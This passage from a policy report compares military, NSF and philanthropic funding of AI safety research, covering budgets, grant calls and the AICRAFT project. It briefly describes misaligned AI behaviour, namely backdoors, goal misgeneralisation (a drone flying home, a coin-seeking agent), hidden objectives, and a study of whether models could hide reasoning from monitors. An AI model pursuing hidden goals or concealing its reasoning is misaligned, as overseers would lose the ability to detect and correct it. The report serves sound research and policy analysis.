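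AI can help with simple tasks, such as comparing thousands of forms with a list of banned institutions, but it is less reliable at working out what a connection means. Staff of a House committee used AI tools for part of a 2025 report on research ties with China. According to Sternstein, the report named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when the laboratory had supported only one. It also treated a Chinese author's paper as DoD-funded because the paper mentioned other work that DoD had funded.

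If serious hidden ties are rare, even an accurate tool would produce mostly false alarms, like TrojAI's backdoor detectors. If it flagged 1,600 of the 27,000 awards, two people could review them all in a year by spending about two and a half hours on each, which may not be enough to understand a researcher's career from records in another language.

Universities worry about these mistakes partly because of the China Initiative. Under that program, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Sternstein that investigators had relied on crude signs such as co-authorship and had mistaken old ties for current ones. He fears that an AI system trained on publication records would do the same. Under DoD's rules, co-authorship with a scientist in China isn't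 enough reason to refuse funding.

Mistakes would probably affect some researchers more than others. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that 570 of 657 allegations of improper foreign influence at the National Institutes of Health involved China. It adds that some Chinese programmes may target ethnically Chinese researchers, which could expose those researchers to more allegations. DARPA says it doesn't collect or consider information about race or national origin, but a system could still treat people differently if it relied on where they had studied or who their co-authors were.

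In August 2026 DoD ordered 30 universities to audit their partnerships with foreign institutions within two weeks or risk losing federal research money. The universities included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins, an official told the Associated Press. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). She said that the council had helped to write the first list, and that most of the council's members had moved away from such partnerships after it appeared.

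All 30 universities complied. *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, a government press release in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, reports that the audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some went further than the list required, ending relationships with unlisted institutions as a precaution. This is clear evidence that a funding condition changed what universities did. The release doesn't name the research fields, so we can't tell whether any work on AI safety stopped.

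### What DoD asks for in its calls

DoD can also influence research through its calls for proposals, before anyone signs an agreement. Widder and colleagues made the most detailed study of these calls. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the government's grants website and removed those from other departments, which left 9,292. They kept only the PDF files, 7,187 in all, because most of the Word files they checked were instructions or templates.

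The researchers used three computer methods to decide what to read. The first was a searchable database. The second grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, so "Faculty Fellowship 2021" and "Faculty Fellowship 2022" would fall into one group. This revealed programmes that DoD repeats every year or every few years. The third was a topic model, which sorted passages into 40 themes based on words that tend to occur together. The researchers drew their conclusions from their own reading of the documents and didn't count how often each pattern occurs.

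Their first finding is that DoD asks for military relevance even when it calls the research basic. In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, DoD invited "blue sky" research with no product in mind but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. DoD also wants the fellowship to train students for the defence workforce. In another call, the Army asked for research on laser sensing and mentioned that it could help aim artillery. The Navy invited both basic and applied work on AI in a single call and made little distinction between them.

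Widder and colleagues conclude that the word "basic" hides a connection to war and makes it easier for researchers to avoid thinking about it. They are right that a sponsor can have a purpose for research labelled "basic". But a required link to national security can be close or very loose, and the quotations don't show how strictly reviewers apply the requirement.

Two later calls suggest that the conditions vary. The Department of War's *Research and Education Program for Historically Black Colleges and Universities* (2026) offers about $50 million for laboratory equipment. Proposals must match the department's research interests, and its own scientists and engineers review them. Applied AI is one of six priority areas, but the department will consider others. In AI Quantified, DARPA judged the two-page abstracts on technical grounds alone. For full proposals, it put scientific merit first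 and relevance to its mission second. An applicant could show relevance with a plan to pass results to other researchers, as long as this would strengthen U.S. defence.

The second finding is a pattern that Widder and colleagues call "one small problem". Officials praise a method's success, admit that it has a flaw, and offer money to fix the flaw under military conditions. In 2021, officials praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, then said it might not work on practical problems. In a 2020 call on adversarial machine learning, they cited the success of self-driving cars as evidence of the technology's value, although such cars were still in limited trials, then noted that tiny changes could easily defeat the technology.

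AI safety researchers often want to study the flaw itself. GARD existed because image classifiers worked well except when attacked, and Explainable AI existed because neural networks were accurate but hard to understand. Much of this safety research therefore gets its money through the same pattern that Widder and colleagues criticise.

The critics' case is strongest where a flaw might be permanent. If nobody can make a network reliable enough to choose targets, DoD should stop trying to use one for that purpose, and another research programme would only delay the decision. But the documents show officials reaching roughly that conclusion. In 2017 and 2018 they wrote of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls for proposals ruled out work that used it, so an admitted flaw has sometimes been a reason to refuse funding. Officials' attitude to deep learning changed around 2020.

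It's also unclear how specific this pattern is to the military. A cancer charity might praise a drug, admit that it fails in a third of patients, and pay for research on why. Widder and colleagues had nearly 37,000 solicitations from other departments in their original download, and could have checked whether civilian agencies write the same way. Without that comparison, the pattern may only show how funders in general ask for research.

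The paper describes its reading as indicative, not a survey of all the documents. It cites about 35 of the 7,187, or 0.5%, chosen for their content. It also says that Carnegie Mellon's support for the military inspired it, so the researchers were not neutral when they began. This doesn't make the quotations less accurate, but other readers might have picked different ones.

The biggest limitation is that calls for proposals, which set out what sponsors wanted, don't show what research laboratories did. Widder and colleagues didn't study the awards that followed, and they say that doing so would deepen their work. A professor could add a paragraph about battlefield uses to a proposal, win the money, and run the experiment she had already planned.

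Academics also influence what the military funds. Widder and colleagues found that new techniques appeared in DoD's funding calls soon after they became popular among academics. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* describes DARPA's programme managers as being in constant contact with researchers, spotting new themes and matching them to military needs. If a manager writes a call based on a professor's suggestion, the professor has helped to set the military's agenda as well as her own.

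### Choosing a different topic

Military money could lead researchers to study different topics, describe the same work differently, or reach different results.

DARPA openly intends to influence what AI researchers study. In its report on AI Forge, DARPA says that a focus on security and reliability helps steer the wider AI community towards capabilities that are vital for national security. It is harder to establish whether such steering works, because we would need to know what the same people would have studied otherwise.

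The best historical evidence comes from natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in the field for about an hour each. Two of the paper's five authors, Gururaja and Widder, also worked on the study of DoD's calls.

Older professors remembered DARPA's early funding as "patient money", which came without required products or a detailed work plan. Researchers demonstrated a program on a small problem, and colleagues were impressed if no machine had done it before. Later DARPA made regular measurement a central condition of its funding. One interviewee credited this to Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001 and wanted to see the numbers every year.

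Other sources put the beginning earlier. According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), DARPA paid in the 1980s for an efficient standard test of speech-to-text programs. Researchers could then make a small change to a program and keep it if the error rate fell, for example from 30 words in 100 to 29. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) adds that DARPA encouraged its grantees to attend workshops where everyone worked on the same tasks. Some participants went on to lead the field, and they continued to rank systems by score.

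DARPA was one of several causes. IBM also promoted common tasks, and statistical methods, which are easy to compare by score, were replacing hand-written rules. The field also grew from 715 publishing researchers in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, so people could no longer judge work by knowing who had done it. In addition, the interviews rely on memories of events 20 or more years earlier.

The interviewees disagreed about whether the change was good. Some said funders dropped ideas that didn't score well immediately, including neural networks, which were neglected until about 2011. Others said benchmarks brought people together and showed that some elegant methods didn't work. Many thought the field now rewards another 2% on a benchmark more than an understanding of how models work, which is the aim of interpretability research. DARPA's AI Quantified program now funds research on why benchmark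 scores mislead, and judges that research partly by a numerical target.

There is stronger evidence for small companies. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studied two types of Air Force awards that ran at the same time. In "conventional" competitions the Air Force specified what it wanted, and in "open" ones companies proposed their own ideas.

In an earlier version of the paper, Howell and colleagues explain that they compared applicants on either side of the cut-off in each competition. If the cut-off is 70 points, a company that scored 71 is probably much like one that scored 69, except that it got the money, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. Open awards led to more commercial innovation and more military use of the technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but made companies more likely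 to stay dependent on the programme.

The companies weren't universities, and few of them would have been doing AI safety research. But the result suggests that the effect of military money depends a lot on how tightly the sponsor specifies the work. SOCOM's 2022 request for software that explains its answers set out what the product had to do, so it is closer to the conventional type, while a service research office that lets a professor propose a question is closer to the open one.

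### Describing the same work differently

A professor might call a project "Shortcut features in image classifiers" when applying to NSF and "Reliable target recognition in unfamiliar terrain" when applying to the Army. If her student trains the same networks on the same photographs in either case, the choice of funder changes the project's description but not the research.

Military money seems to change what is studied, though there is little direct evidence of how often. Widder and colleagues argue that applicants learn to think about problems as DoD does because it improves their chances of funding, but they infer this from the calls for proposals and didn't interview applicants. Money from AI Quantified had no obvious effect on the subject of the Maryland study of reworded questions, since a civilian agency could have paid for the same experiments.

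But a new description can lead to a new topic. In 2016 the Vannevar Bush fellowship's neuroscience section asked for links between brains and machines that would help people recover from brain injuries. Later versions asked for links between troops and AI systems. A laboratory that designs electrodes could have applied under either version with much the same plan for its first year. By the third year, under a later version, it might be recruiting different volunteers and measuring reaction times instead of recovery.

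### Reaching different results

The most serious effect would be on findings, for example if military-funded researchers reported that a defence worked when independent researchers found that it didn't. No published study seems to have compared the two groups in AI safety.

Such a comparison would be difficult because many projects have several sponsors. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), a study of how people work with robots, would be hard to class as military or civilian because it acknowledges five NSF grants, awards from Cisco and Meta, a DARPA award for young professors and an agreement with the Army Research Laboratory. Researchers also move between sponsors. For *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (2015), Piore, Colatat and Reynolds interviewed MIT professors who had worked on DARPA projects, and nearly all also had experience with NSF.

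The comparison would be even harder to interpret because funders choose whom to fund. Suppose 60% of military-funded papers on robustness reported that a defence had failed, compared with 40% of other papers. DARPA's funding might have made researchers more critical, or DARPA might have chosen researchers who were already good at breaking defences.

The published record doesn't suggest that military sponsors suppress bad news about AI. The closing report on TrojAI says that nobody can reliably remove a backdoor, and the Army's researchers reported that all three of their drones had broken. But such findings don't threaten a research office, because an unsolved flaw is a reason to fund the next programme. Any bias could therefore be towards making problems look serious. A military office that had already bought the drone would have an incentive to make them look minor.

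Publication rules could distort the evidence even if every researcher is honest. Suppose universities publish ten methods for detecting when a classifier is unsure, all of which work on public photographs. Companies then test the methods on military drones, and four fail. The universities can publish without approval because their work is fundamental research, but the companies need approval from DARPA. If DARPA withheld it, other researchers would read about the ten successes but not the four failures.

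## How does National Science Foundation funding differ?

A professor who doesn't want a military sponsor's targets or security rules can apply to NSF instead. NSF mostly lets researchers choose their own question, asks outside experts to judge it, and pays for knowledge that anyone can use. Since 2023 it has planned or awarded about $49 million for three efforts to make AI safer or easier to understand, and work under all three continued into 2026. But NSF has closed the call for proposals most directly about safety, and the White House wants to cut the agency's budget by more than half. NSF is also a partner in AI Forge, so a researcher can now apply for NSF-backed money and end up working on a military problem.

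### How NSF chooses

An NSF programme officer checks that a proposal is complete and follows the rules, then usually sends it to outside experts in the field. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, the experts judge its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. Reviewers should also consider how the researchers "will know if they succeed", according to the agency's guide for applicants.

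A professor's proposal to study why image classifiers rely on backgrounds could score well on the NSF's first criterion, intellectual merit, if the explanation might hold for neural networks in general. For the second, broader impacts, she could mention medical scanners that make the same mistake, or the students she would train. She wouldn't have to connect the work to an agency's mission, which DARPA would require.

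NSF makes the funding decisions, with advice from reviewers. It may pick a lower-rated proposal because the idea is risky but could transform the field, or because the proposal differs from projects that NSF already supports. In fiscal year 2025, NSF evaluated 38,047 proposals from universities and colleges and funded 7,506 of them, or 20%, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

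Outside experts have recently lost some influence over NSF's funding decisions. NSF used to require three reviews for most proposals. A December 2025 policy, quoted by the University of Utah, requires only two, and one can come from NSF's own staff. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported the change from a staff memo that the journal *Science* had obtained. If one reviewer's score is typically off by a point, the average of three is off by about 0.58 points (1 ÷ √3) and the average of two by 0.71, so the loss of accuracy is fairly small. The shift in power may matter more, since NSF also gave programme officers more discretion over how many reviews a proposal needs. This makes their role a little closer to that of DARPA's programme managers, though NSF's officers still choose among questions that researchers have proposed.

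It's unclear who will oversee the criteria now. The National Science Board, a body of outside advisers, used to oversee them and also approved NSF's largest awards. NSF (2025) published the board's advice to keep both criteria, rename broader impacts "Societal Benefits", and clarify how awards should fit the agency's strategy. President Trump fired the whole board on 24 April 2026, and he had not named replacements when CC Daily's *Speak up to protect the National Science Foundation's ATE program* (2026) reported on the firings in May.

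### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's clearest safety programme was *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research on systems that contain machine learning. NSF planned to spend $20 million on it, half in 2023 and half in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, contributed $5 million as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. NSF barred Open Philanthropy's employees from taking part in any proposal.

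The call listed several "silent failures", in which a system goes wrong without crashing or making an obvious mistake. One was reporting unjustified confidence about unfamiliar data. Another was "competently achieving unintended objectives", or goal misgeneralisation, as with the drone that learned to fly to its base instead of escorting trucks. DARPA put the same problem on its AI Forge list three years later.

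NSF required teams to define safety in plain English, list the conditions under which their definition would hold, and back the claim with experiments or proofs. For instance, a team might claim that when the vehicle classifier reports at least 90% confidence, it is wrong at most one time in ten, even over towns that weren't in its training data. The team would then have to specify what kinds of town it meant. NSF rejected proposals that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy, such as one that just promised to raise the classifier's score from 97% to 98%.

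The programme excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, so NSF would have considered a proposal about the dirt-and-asphalt problem but not one about the sticker on the tank. DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes focus instead on failures that someone causes on purpose.

NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. Most of them concern machines in the physical world, such as self-driving cars, robots and power grids. A Princeton team is developing a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe. Researchers at the University of Virginia are looking for rare but realistic traffic situations in which driving software fails, so they can correct it. Only Harvard's project summary mentions generative AI such as ChatGPT. The programme's general aims applied well to language models, but it seems to have spent fairly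 little on them.

The last deadline was in January 2024. NSF has archived the call and doesn't seem to have issued a successor. Projects could last three or four years, so some are still going. GrantEngine, a website that copies grant listings, shows one that tests its methods on small self-driving cars and apparently runs until July 2027.

### An institute for trust

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) opened in May 2023 with $20 million from NSF and NIST. The University of Maryland (2023), which leads the institute, says it brings together AI researchers, social scientists, lawyers and policy experts. TRAILS also works with communities that AI affects, so its researchers can ask what trust means to people who never chose to use a system. The military's centre at Carnegie Mellon, by contrast, studies whether soldiers' trust in a machine matches its reliability.

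In August 2026, TRAILS gave $515,000 to five small projects, on subjects such as how to rebuild trust after an AI system fails. Each grant is between $40,000 and $160,000 and pays for early results that researchers can use to compete for larger awards.

TRAILS is one of 22 AI institutes that NSF supported in 2025, and its long-term future is uncertain. NSF has renewed an institute for AI and physics, founded in 2020, for another five years and raised its funding from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, according to Tufts, one of the institute's partners. TRAILS would come up for renewal in about 2028. But NSF plans to direct new money for the institutes in 2027 towards AI for science and the overlap between AI and quantum technology, and TRAILS, which studies law and trust, doesn't fit either priority.

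### A shared microscope for large models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the most direct NSF investment in interpretability. NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the project to give researchers access to the internal computations of large language models, which most universities can't afford to run.

Memory alone is a serious obstacle to running large models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes, so a laboratory needs three 80-gigabyte processors just to load it. Fifty laboratories with their own copies would need 150 processors. NDIF keeps one copy of a model running and lets many researchers send it experiments, which works well as long as they don't all need it at once.

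Researchers can use NDIF to change a feature and see what happens to the model's answer, as with the dirt feature in the tiny tank classifier, but in a model with millions of features. *NDIF*, a 2026 presentation of the project's tools, compares this to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can't do without it.

AI Forge teams that don't get the companies' model weights could also develop their methods on NDIF's open models at little cost.

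The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028. By August 2025 NSF had obligated $6.19 million, according to HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. That left about $2.8 million of the announced sum to come from later budgets.

### Ordinary grants

NSF also supports relevant work through general programmes. Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, its main programme for research on computer security and privacy, is a natural place to fund the work on adversaries that Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded. NSF lists the programme among its agency-wide investments in the 2027 request but, unlike AI and quantum science, it doesn't have its own chapter. There seems to be no published total for the programme's spending on research into attacks on AI.

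Individual professors can win interpretability grants too. AI Analytics' *Toward Interpretable AI*, a copy of an award record, describes a grant to Zhengming Ding at Tulane University for models that reason in steps people can follow. It is worth about $598,000 over five years from July 2026, or about $120,000 a year. An AI Forge project can spend more than 12 times as much in a year, but Ding can follow an idea for five years without having to win another grant.

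Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, TRAILS and NDIF total about $49 million over roughly five years. That is around $10 million a year, or 1% of the $965 million NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025. Safety's actual share is higher, because this total leaves out ordinary grants like Ding's.

### Terminations and budgets

*Science Policy News from AIP* (APS News, 2026) reported that NSF and the National Institutes of Health cancelled thousands of grants in fiscal year 2025. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, counts 1,752 at NSF, but its blog is a weak source for an official figure. No public breakdown seems to identify AI safety grants among those cancelled. TRAILS and NDIF survived, but a small grant to one professor could have ended without much notice. By April 2026, NSF was making new awards even more slowly than in 2025.

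Congress has protected most of NSF's budget so far. The administration proposed a 57% cut for 2026, but lawmakers agreed on about $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The figures for 2027 are still in dispute.

| NSF budget | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2026, enacted | 8.75 |
| 2027, White House request | 3.96 |
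| 2027, House proposal | 7.0 |
| 2027, Senate proposal | 8.83 |

These figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. The request excludes $900 million for an Antarctic ship. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the Senate published its bill only in November. The government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December. The final figure is usually much closer to the Senate's, according to CC Daily.

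AI would do better than most subjects under the White House request. NSF's spending on it would fall by 32%, from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, but AI's share of NSF's budget would rise from about 11% to 17%. The White House also promises support for "interpretability, control and robustness", which are AI Forge's three original research areas, but gives no figure for them.

Research on AI and society is at greater risk. The administration wants to close NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences and move only the grants that match the administration's priorities to other parts of the agency. This could affect future work like that of TRAILS. The Senate explicitly rejects the closure in its draft, while the House doesn't mention it in its own.

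The same White House request would raise defence spending by 42% and cut other spending by 10%, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). It would also cut DoD's funding for basic research, so little of the increase would reach professors who might otherwise apply to NSF.

### Philanthropic and British money

Private donors make smaller grants, often for questions more closely related to the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving has given $270,000 to Sarah Wiegreffe, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, according to the university's *UMD's Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency*. Her grant is less than half the size of Ding's. Companies monitor many models by reading the reasoning that the models write out before answering. Wiegreffe wants to find out how difficult a task must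 be before a model needs to write out its reasoning, and whether a model could hide calculations in its choice of words.

The British government's Alignment Project is a better comparison for a whole programme. It has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, fewer than 8%. The average grant would be £450,000 if those 60 projects received all the money, but the institute plans further rounds.

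Some of this money goes to work that AI Forge does not cover. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using a grant to develop an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. Its researchers train the checker to minimize its tendency to pursue goals. Another grant supports economists at Yale and MIT studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. American researchers can therefore get money for alignment research from the British government, one of whose partners is an AI company, without applying to DARPA or NSF.

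### Three funders compared

Where possible, this comparison uses calls and awards related to AI safety, but SOCOM's column relies mostly on its general call for technology.

| | NSF | DARPA | SOCOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the problem | Usually the researcher, within a broad programme | A programme manager; for AI Forge, companies and agencies advise | Military users and the offices that buy their equipment |
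| Typical size and length | About $0.6 million over five years for one professor; up to $1.5 million over four years for a safety team | Up to $1.5 million for a year in AI Forge; about $4 million over two years for a company in SABER | $3 million to $15 million over two to five years in its 2023 call |
| Review | Mostly outside experts, who judge merit and benefits to society | Scientific merit, then relevance to the mission, in AI Quantified | Users and buyers judge whether a unit needs the product |
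| Publication | Researchers publish without approval | Free for fundamental research; otherwise DARPA must approve | Depends on the contract, and approval is likely for a prototype |
| Who may take part | U.S. universities and non-profit research bodies, in the safety call | Universities and companies; only citizens and permanent residents can lead AI Forge projects | Mostly companies, though universities can apply; export controls may exclude foreign staff |
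| What counts as success | New knowledge, or strong evidence for a precise claim about safety | Meeting a numerical target or giving a convincing demonstration | A prototype that works in realistic conditions and that troops can use |

NSF tries to answer applicants within six months, much longer than SOCOM's two 30-day reviews. The two deadlines for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems were about eight months apart, a little longer than the usual gap between AI Forge calls.

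### One project, three pitches

The following project is hypothetical, but each version of it follows the agencies' published calls for proposals. A university team wants to find what inside a model makes it overconfident.

The model is a vehicle classifier that gives each photograph one score for "tank" and another for "bus". It turns the gap between them, d, into a level of confidence:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

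The gap is typically 2 over familiar ground, so the classifier reports 88% confidence, and it is right 88% of the time. The gap is typically 4 over an unfamiliar town in strong sunlight, so the classifier reports 98% confidence, but it is right only 75% of the time, making it overconfident by 23 percentage points.

The team suspects an internal feature that responds to contrast and multiplies both scores. When they reset this feature to its usual value, the gap falls back to 2 and the confidence to 88%. The answers don't change, because the same score is still higher. The feature explains 10 of the 23 points, and the team still has to find the cause of the other 13.

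The professor would propose to NSF a study of why networks report higher confidence when they have less information. She would test several kinds of network on public photographs, and might include medical scans to check for the same mechanism. Under the safety call, she would have had to define the property she wanted, such as reported confidence never exceeding true accuracy by more than five points, and the changes in lighting and terrain for which it should hold. The programme would not have covered an enemy who painted vehicles to increase the contrast. She could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, which might support two doctoral students. Evidence that contrast was not the main cause would still be worth publishing. Since that call has closed, she would now have to send the proposal to one of NSF's general computing programmes.

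In a **DARPA** proposal, she would address a problem on the AI Forge list, such as finding the causes of failures. Her university could submit only one abstract, so she would first have to be chosen over her colleagues. She would have to promise results within 12 months. For example, she might promise to identify the mechanism in a large open model by month four and to predict the model's overconfidence on new photographs to within five points by month ten. She would also explain why a commander needs this, and could use the example of the enemy with the paint. If the mechanism differed in every model, she would have learned something important but might have little to demonstrate at the end.

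To apply to SOCOM, she would probably need a company as a partner. Their one-page summary would first explain that operators act on the drone's wrong identifications because it reports them with high confidence. They would then propose software that corrects the drone's confidence levels during flight, with a prototype ready for a field trial in two years. The reviewers would want to know whether the software fits on the drone's small computer and whether operators make fewer mistakes with it.

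SOCOM might not need to know the cause. With some labelled photographs of the town, an engineer could spend an afternoon dividing every gap by 3.64, which lowers the typical confidence from 98% to 75%. That removes all 23 points of overconfidence, whereas the researchers' discovery removes only ten.

But the quick fix fails when the drone returns to familiar ground. There, dividing the gap of 2 by 3.64 gives a confidence of 63%, although the classifier is right 88% of the time, so the drone would ask people for help far too often. SOCOM could store a separate divisor for each place, but only if someone had already labelled photographs from there. Resetting the contrast feature requires no local photographs and leaves the classifier's confidence correct on familiar ground. SOCOM often sends people to new places at short notice, so the slower research could be the better investment, though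 this would be hard to show in a one-page summary.

The three versions would also lead to different publications. Under the NSF grant, the professor could publish a list of the exact conditions in which a classifier becomes overconfident. If the classifier were SOCOM's, an enemy could use that list to decide when to move its vehicles, so the command would have good reason to keep it secret.

### How far the contrast holds

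Ding's grant and a SOCOM prototype roughly fit the description of NSF as the funder of open, curiosity-driven science and DoD as the funder of secret work on weapons, but much of the AI safety research between these two examples does not.

NSF has never been wholly separate from defence. The law that created it in 1950 lists "to secure the national defense" among its purposes. It is now a partner in AI Forge, a programme that serves military and intelligence agencies. NSF takes part through its directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships (TIP), whose head, Erwin Gianchandani, said NSF was excited to link AI companies and universities with "use cases surfaced by the intelligence community".

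That directorate's budget rose by 46% between 2024 and 2026, from $618 million to $901 million, according to Joel Widder's *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (2026). (He is not the Widder who studied DoD's calls for proposals.) NSF's six older research directorates, including computing, which ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, lost 16% over the same period. Much of the new directorate's money goes to small businesses, so its growth doesn't measure military influence, but it does mean that less of NSF's budget goes to questions professors choose for themselves.

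NSF also sometimes manages research as DARPA does. In the 2027 request, it describes new "Tech Labs", whose full-time teams will receive money as they reach milestones. Its safety call was also quite prescriptive. It returned proposals without review if they lacked a section on any one of four required subjects, and it required the larger projects to include experiments on a real system.

DoD funds a lot of research that resembles the work NSF supports. GARD's researchers published all their work, and the service research offices let professors propose questions within broad topics. In its memo, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that both DARPA and NSF fund basic research on interpretability.

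NSF and the military often fund the same researchers. Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang belong to TRAILS, which NSF and NIST fund, and also share DARPA's award to the Maryland and New York team. TRAILS announced that award and cited faulty medical and legal advice as examples of harm the research could prevent. Wiegreffe, who has a philanthropic grant, works at the University of Maryland's institute for advanced computing. Research there funded by NSF, DARPA and Coefficient Giving is probably hard to tell apart.

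The funders differ more in the research they make possible than in their researchers' daily work. A professor can propose a question to NSF that no funder has asked for, and can work on it for five years if the expert reviewers like it. She can also study failures that don't matter to any military user, such as overconfidence in a hospital's scanner. DARPA can spend far more on a problem in a year and can pay a separate team to check the answer. SOCOM can show a method to the people who would rely on it.

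A safety researcher may not have all of these options at once. NSF stopped accepting proposals to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in January 2024. AI Forge, which DARPA leads, now seems to be the only call with NSF's name on it that is devoted to interpretability, control and robustness.

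## Do military needs and AI safety goals coincide?

In early 2026 DARPA paid AE Studio, a technology company with its own safety research group, to test ideas from alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. DARPA was trying a quicker way to reach safety researchers than a formal call for proposals. AE Studio argues that the military needs alignment as much as safety researchers do. This argument is good for systems that fail, or pursue the wrong goal, without anyone noticing, but much weaker on which uses of AI to allow and how long to wait for evidence of safety. There is little public evidence that safety research has reached the systems the military uses.

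### Six ideas, two weeks each

AE Studio called the project AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent). The project was based on the hypothesis that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, while the United States has far more machine learning engineers than alignment researchers. So AE Studio offered six researchers an engineering team for two weeks each.

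A researcher would spend about four hours on the project, planning the experiment, answering messages and watching a weekly demonstration. The engineers would work at least 60 hours. The researcher would get $1,000 and a final report, and AE Studio would recommend the most promising projects to DARPA for another three months of work. Researchers applied with a 500-word abstract, due by 27 March. Mike Vaiana of AE Studio said the company was judging the proposals itself and especially wanted ideas nobody else would test.

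Two weeks is long enough to find out that some ideas don't work. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a two-week test passes 70% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. The chance that at least one of the six ideas is good is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). An idea that passes has a 28% chance of being good (0.07 ÷ 0.25), up from 10%. That would justify three more months of work, but not much confidence in the method.

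One prospective applicant asked who would own the code and data, and what approval a researcher would need to publish. Without the code, other researchers would find it hard to check a result from such a short experiment.

AE Studio planned to notify applicants in April, but no results from AICRAFT seem to be public. Vaiana has also advertised a "new government-funded research program" with the same design of six researchers and two-week sprints. It may be a second round of AICRAFT, but the advertisement mentions neither DARPA nor AICRAFT. The new program is also narrower, since each proposal must address one of six questions chosen by AE Studio, whereas AICRAFT accepted any testable idea about alignment, control or interpretability.

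### The argument for taking part

AE Studio's chief executive had argued for government funding a year earlier, in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025). He disputed the common belief that alignment is a tax, meaning that a safer model must be slower or less useful. His main example is a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Researchers developed it to make models less harmful, and companies adopted it largely because customers preferred the results.

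He compares alignment to the development of the F-16 fighter. A small group of designers wanted a light, agile aircraft, and military leaders thought them naive until it outperformed heavier fighters. He also wants DARPA-style programmes to back many unusual ideas at once, since a few successes could make up for the failures.

When recruiting for AICRAFT, AE Studio also argued that the armed forces can't field a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. In its view, this gives the military a reason to fix faults that companies can sometimes tolerate, and the military also has the budget to do so. AE Studio concluded that researchers who want alignment solved should help.

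Rosenblatt supports his claim about the tax with ten papers from 2023 to 2025. Most report more accurate or more helpful answers. In one, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions instead of copying right ones, and the models did better at mathematics with only about 50,000 examples. But a model can be excellent at mathematics and still have the wrong goal, so the papers are weak evidence that methods for finding hidden goals would also improve performance. If those methods did, companies would have a reason to develop them without DARPA's money. Rosenblatt answers that funders crowd into a few popular approaches and neglect the rest. That is a sensible argument for public funding, but not for military funding in particular.

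The F-16 comparison has a similar weakness. Pilots could fly the new aircraft against a heavier one and see which won, but no comparable test can reveal every hidden goal in an AI system. *Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a real example. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. A buyer who tested the agent only on the original levels would have approved it. An army can refuse to field a system because of a fault it knows about, but not because of a hidden objective it hasn't found.

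DoD's leaders have also said they will accept some known risk. In their January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, they wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". So the claim that the military *can't* field such systems is too strong.

The history of the Patriot air defence missile supports a more modest version of this argument. In 1991 a timing error made a Patriot battery miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The military kept using Patriot, and CNAS says such accidents led to decades of investment in testing. The military will field flawed systems, but it will pay to fix faults after they cause visible failures that engineers can trace. The same incentive may produce much less progress on neural networks, because engineers can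 trace a timing error by reading the code but can't trace a wrongly learned goal that way.

### When a better machine does more damage

CNAS wants the military to treat misalignment separately from ordinary unreliability, because the usual remedy for unreliability, making the machine more capable, can make a misaligned machine more dangerous. Suppose a drone has learned to treat any vehicle on a dirt road as a tank. With a poor camera, it notices 60 of every 100 buses on dirt roads and marks them as targets. A better camera, working as intended, raises that number to 95.

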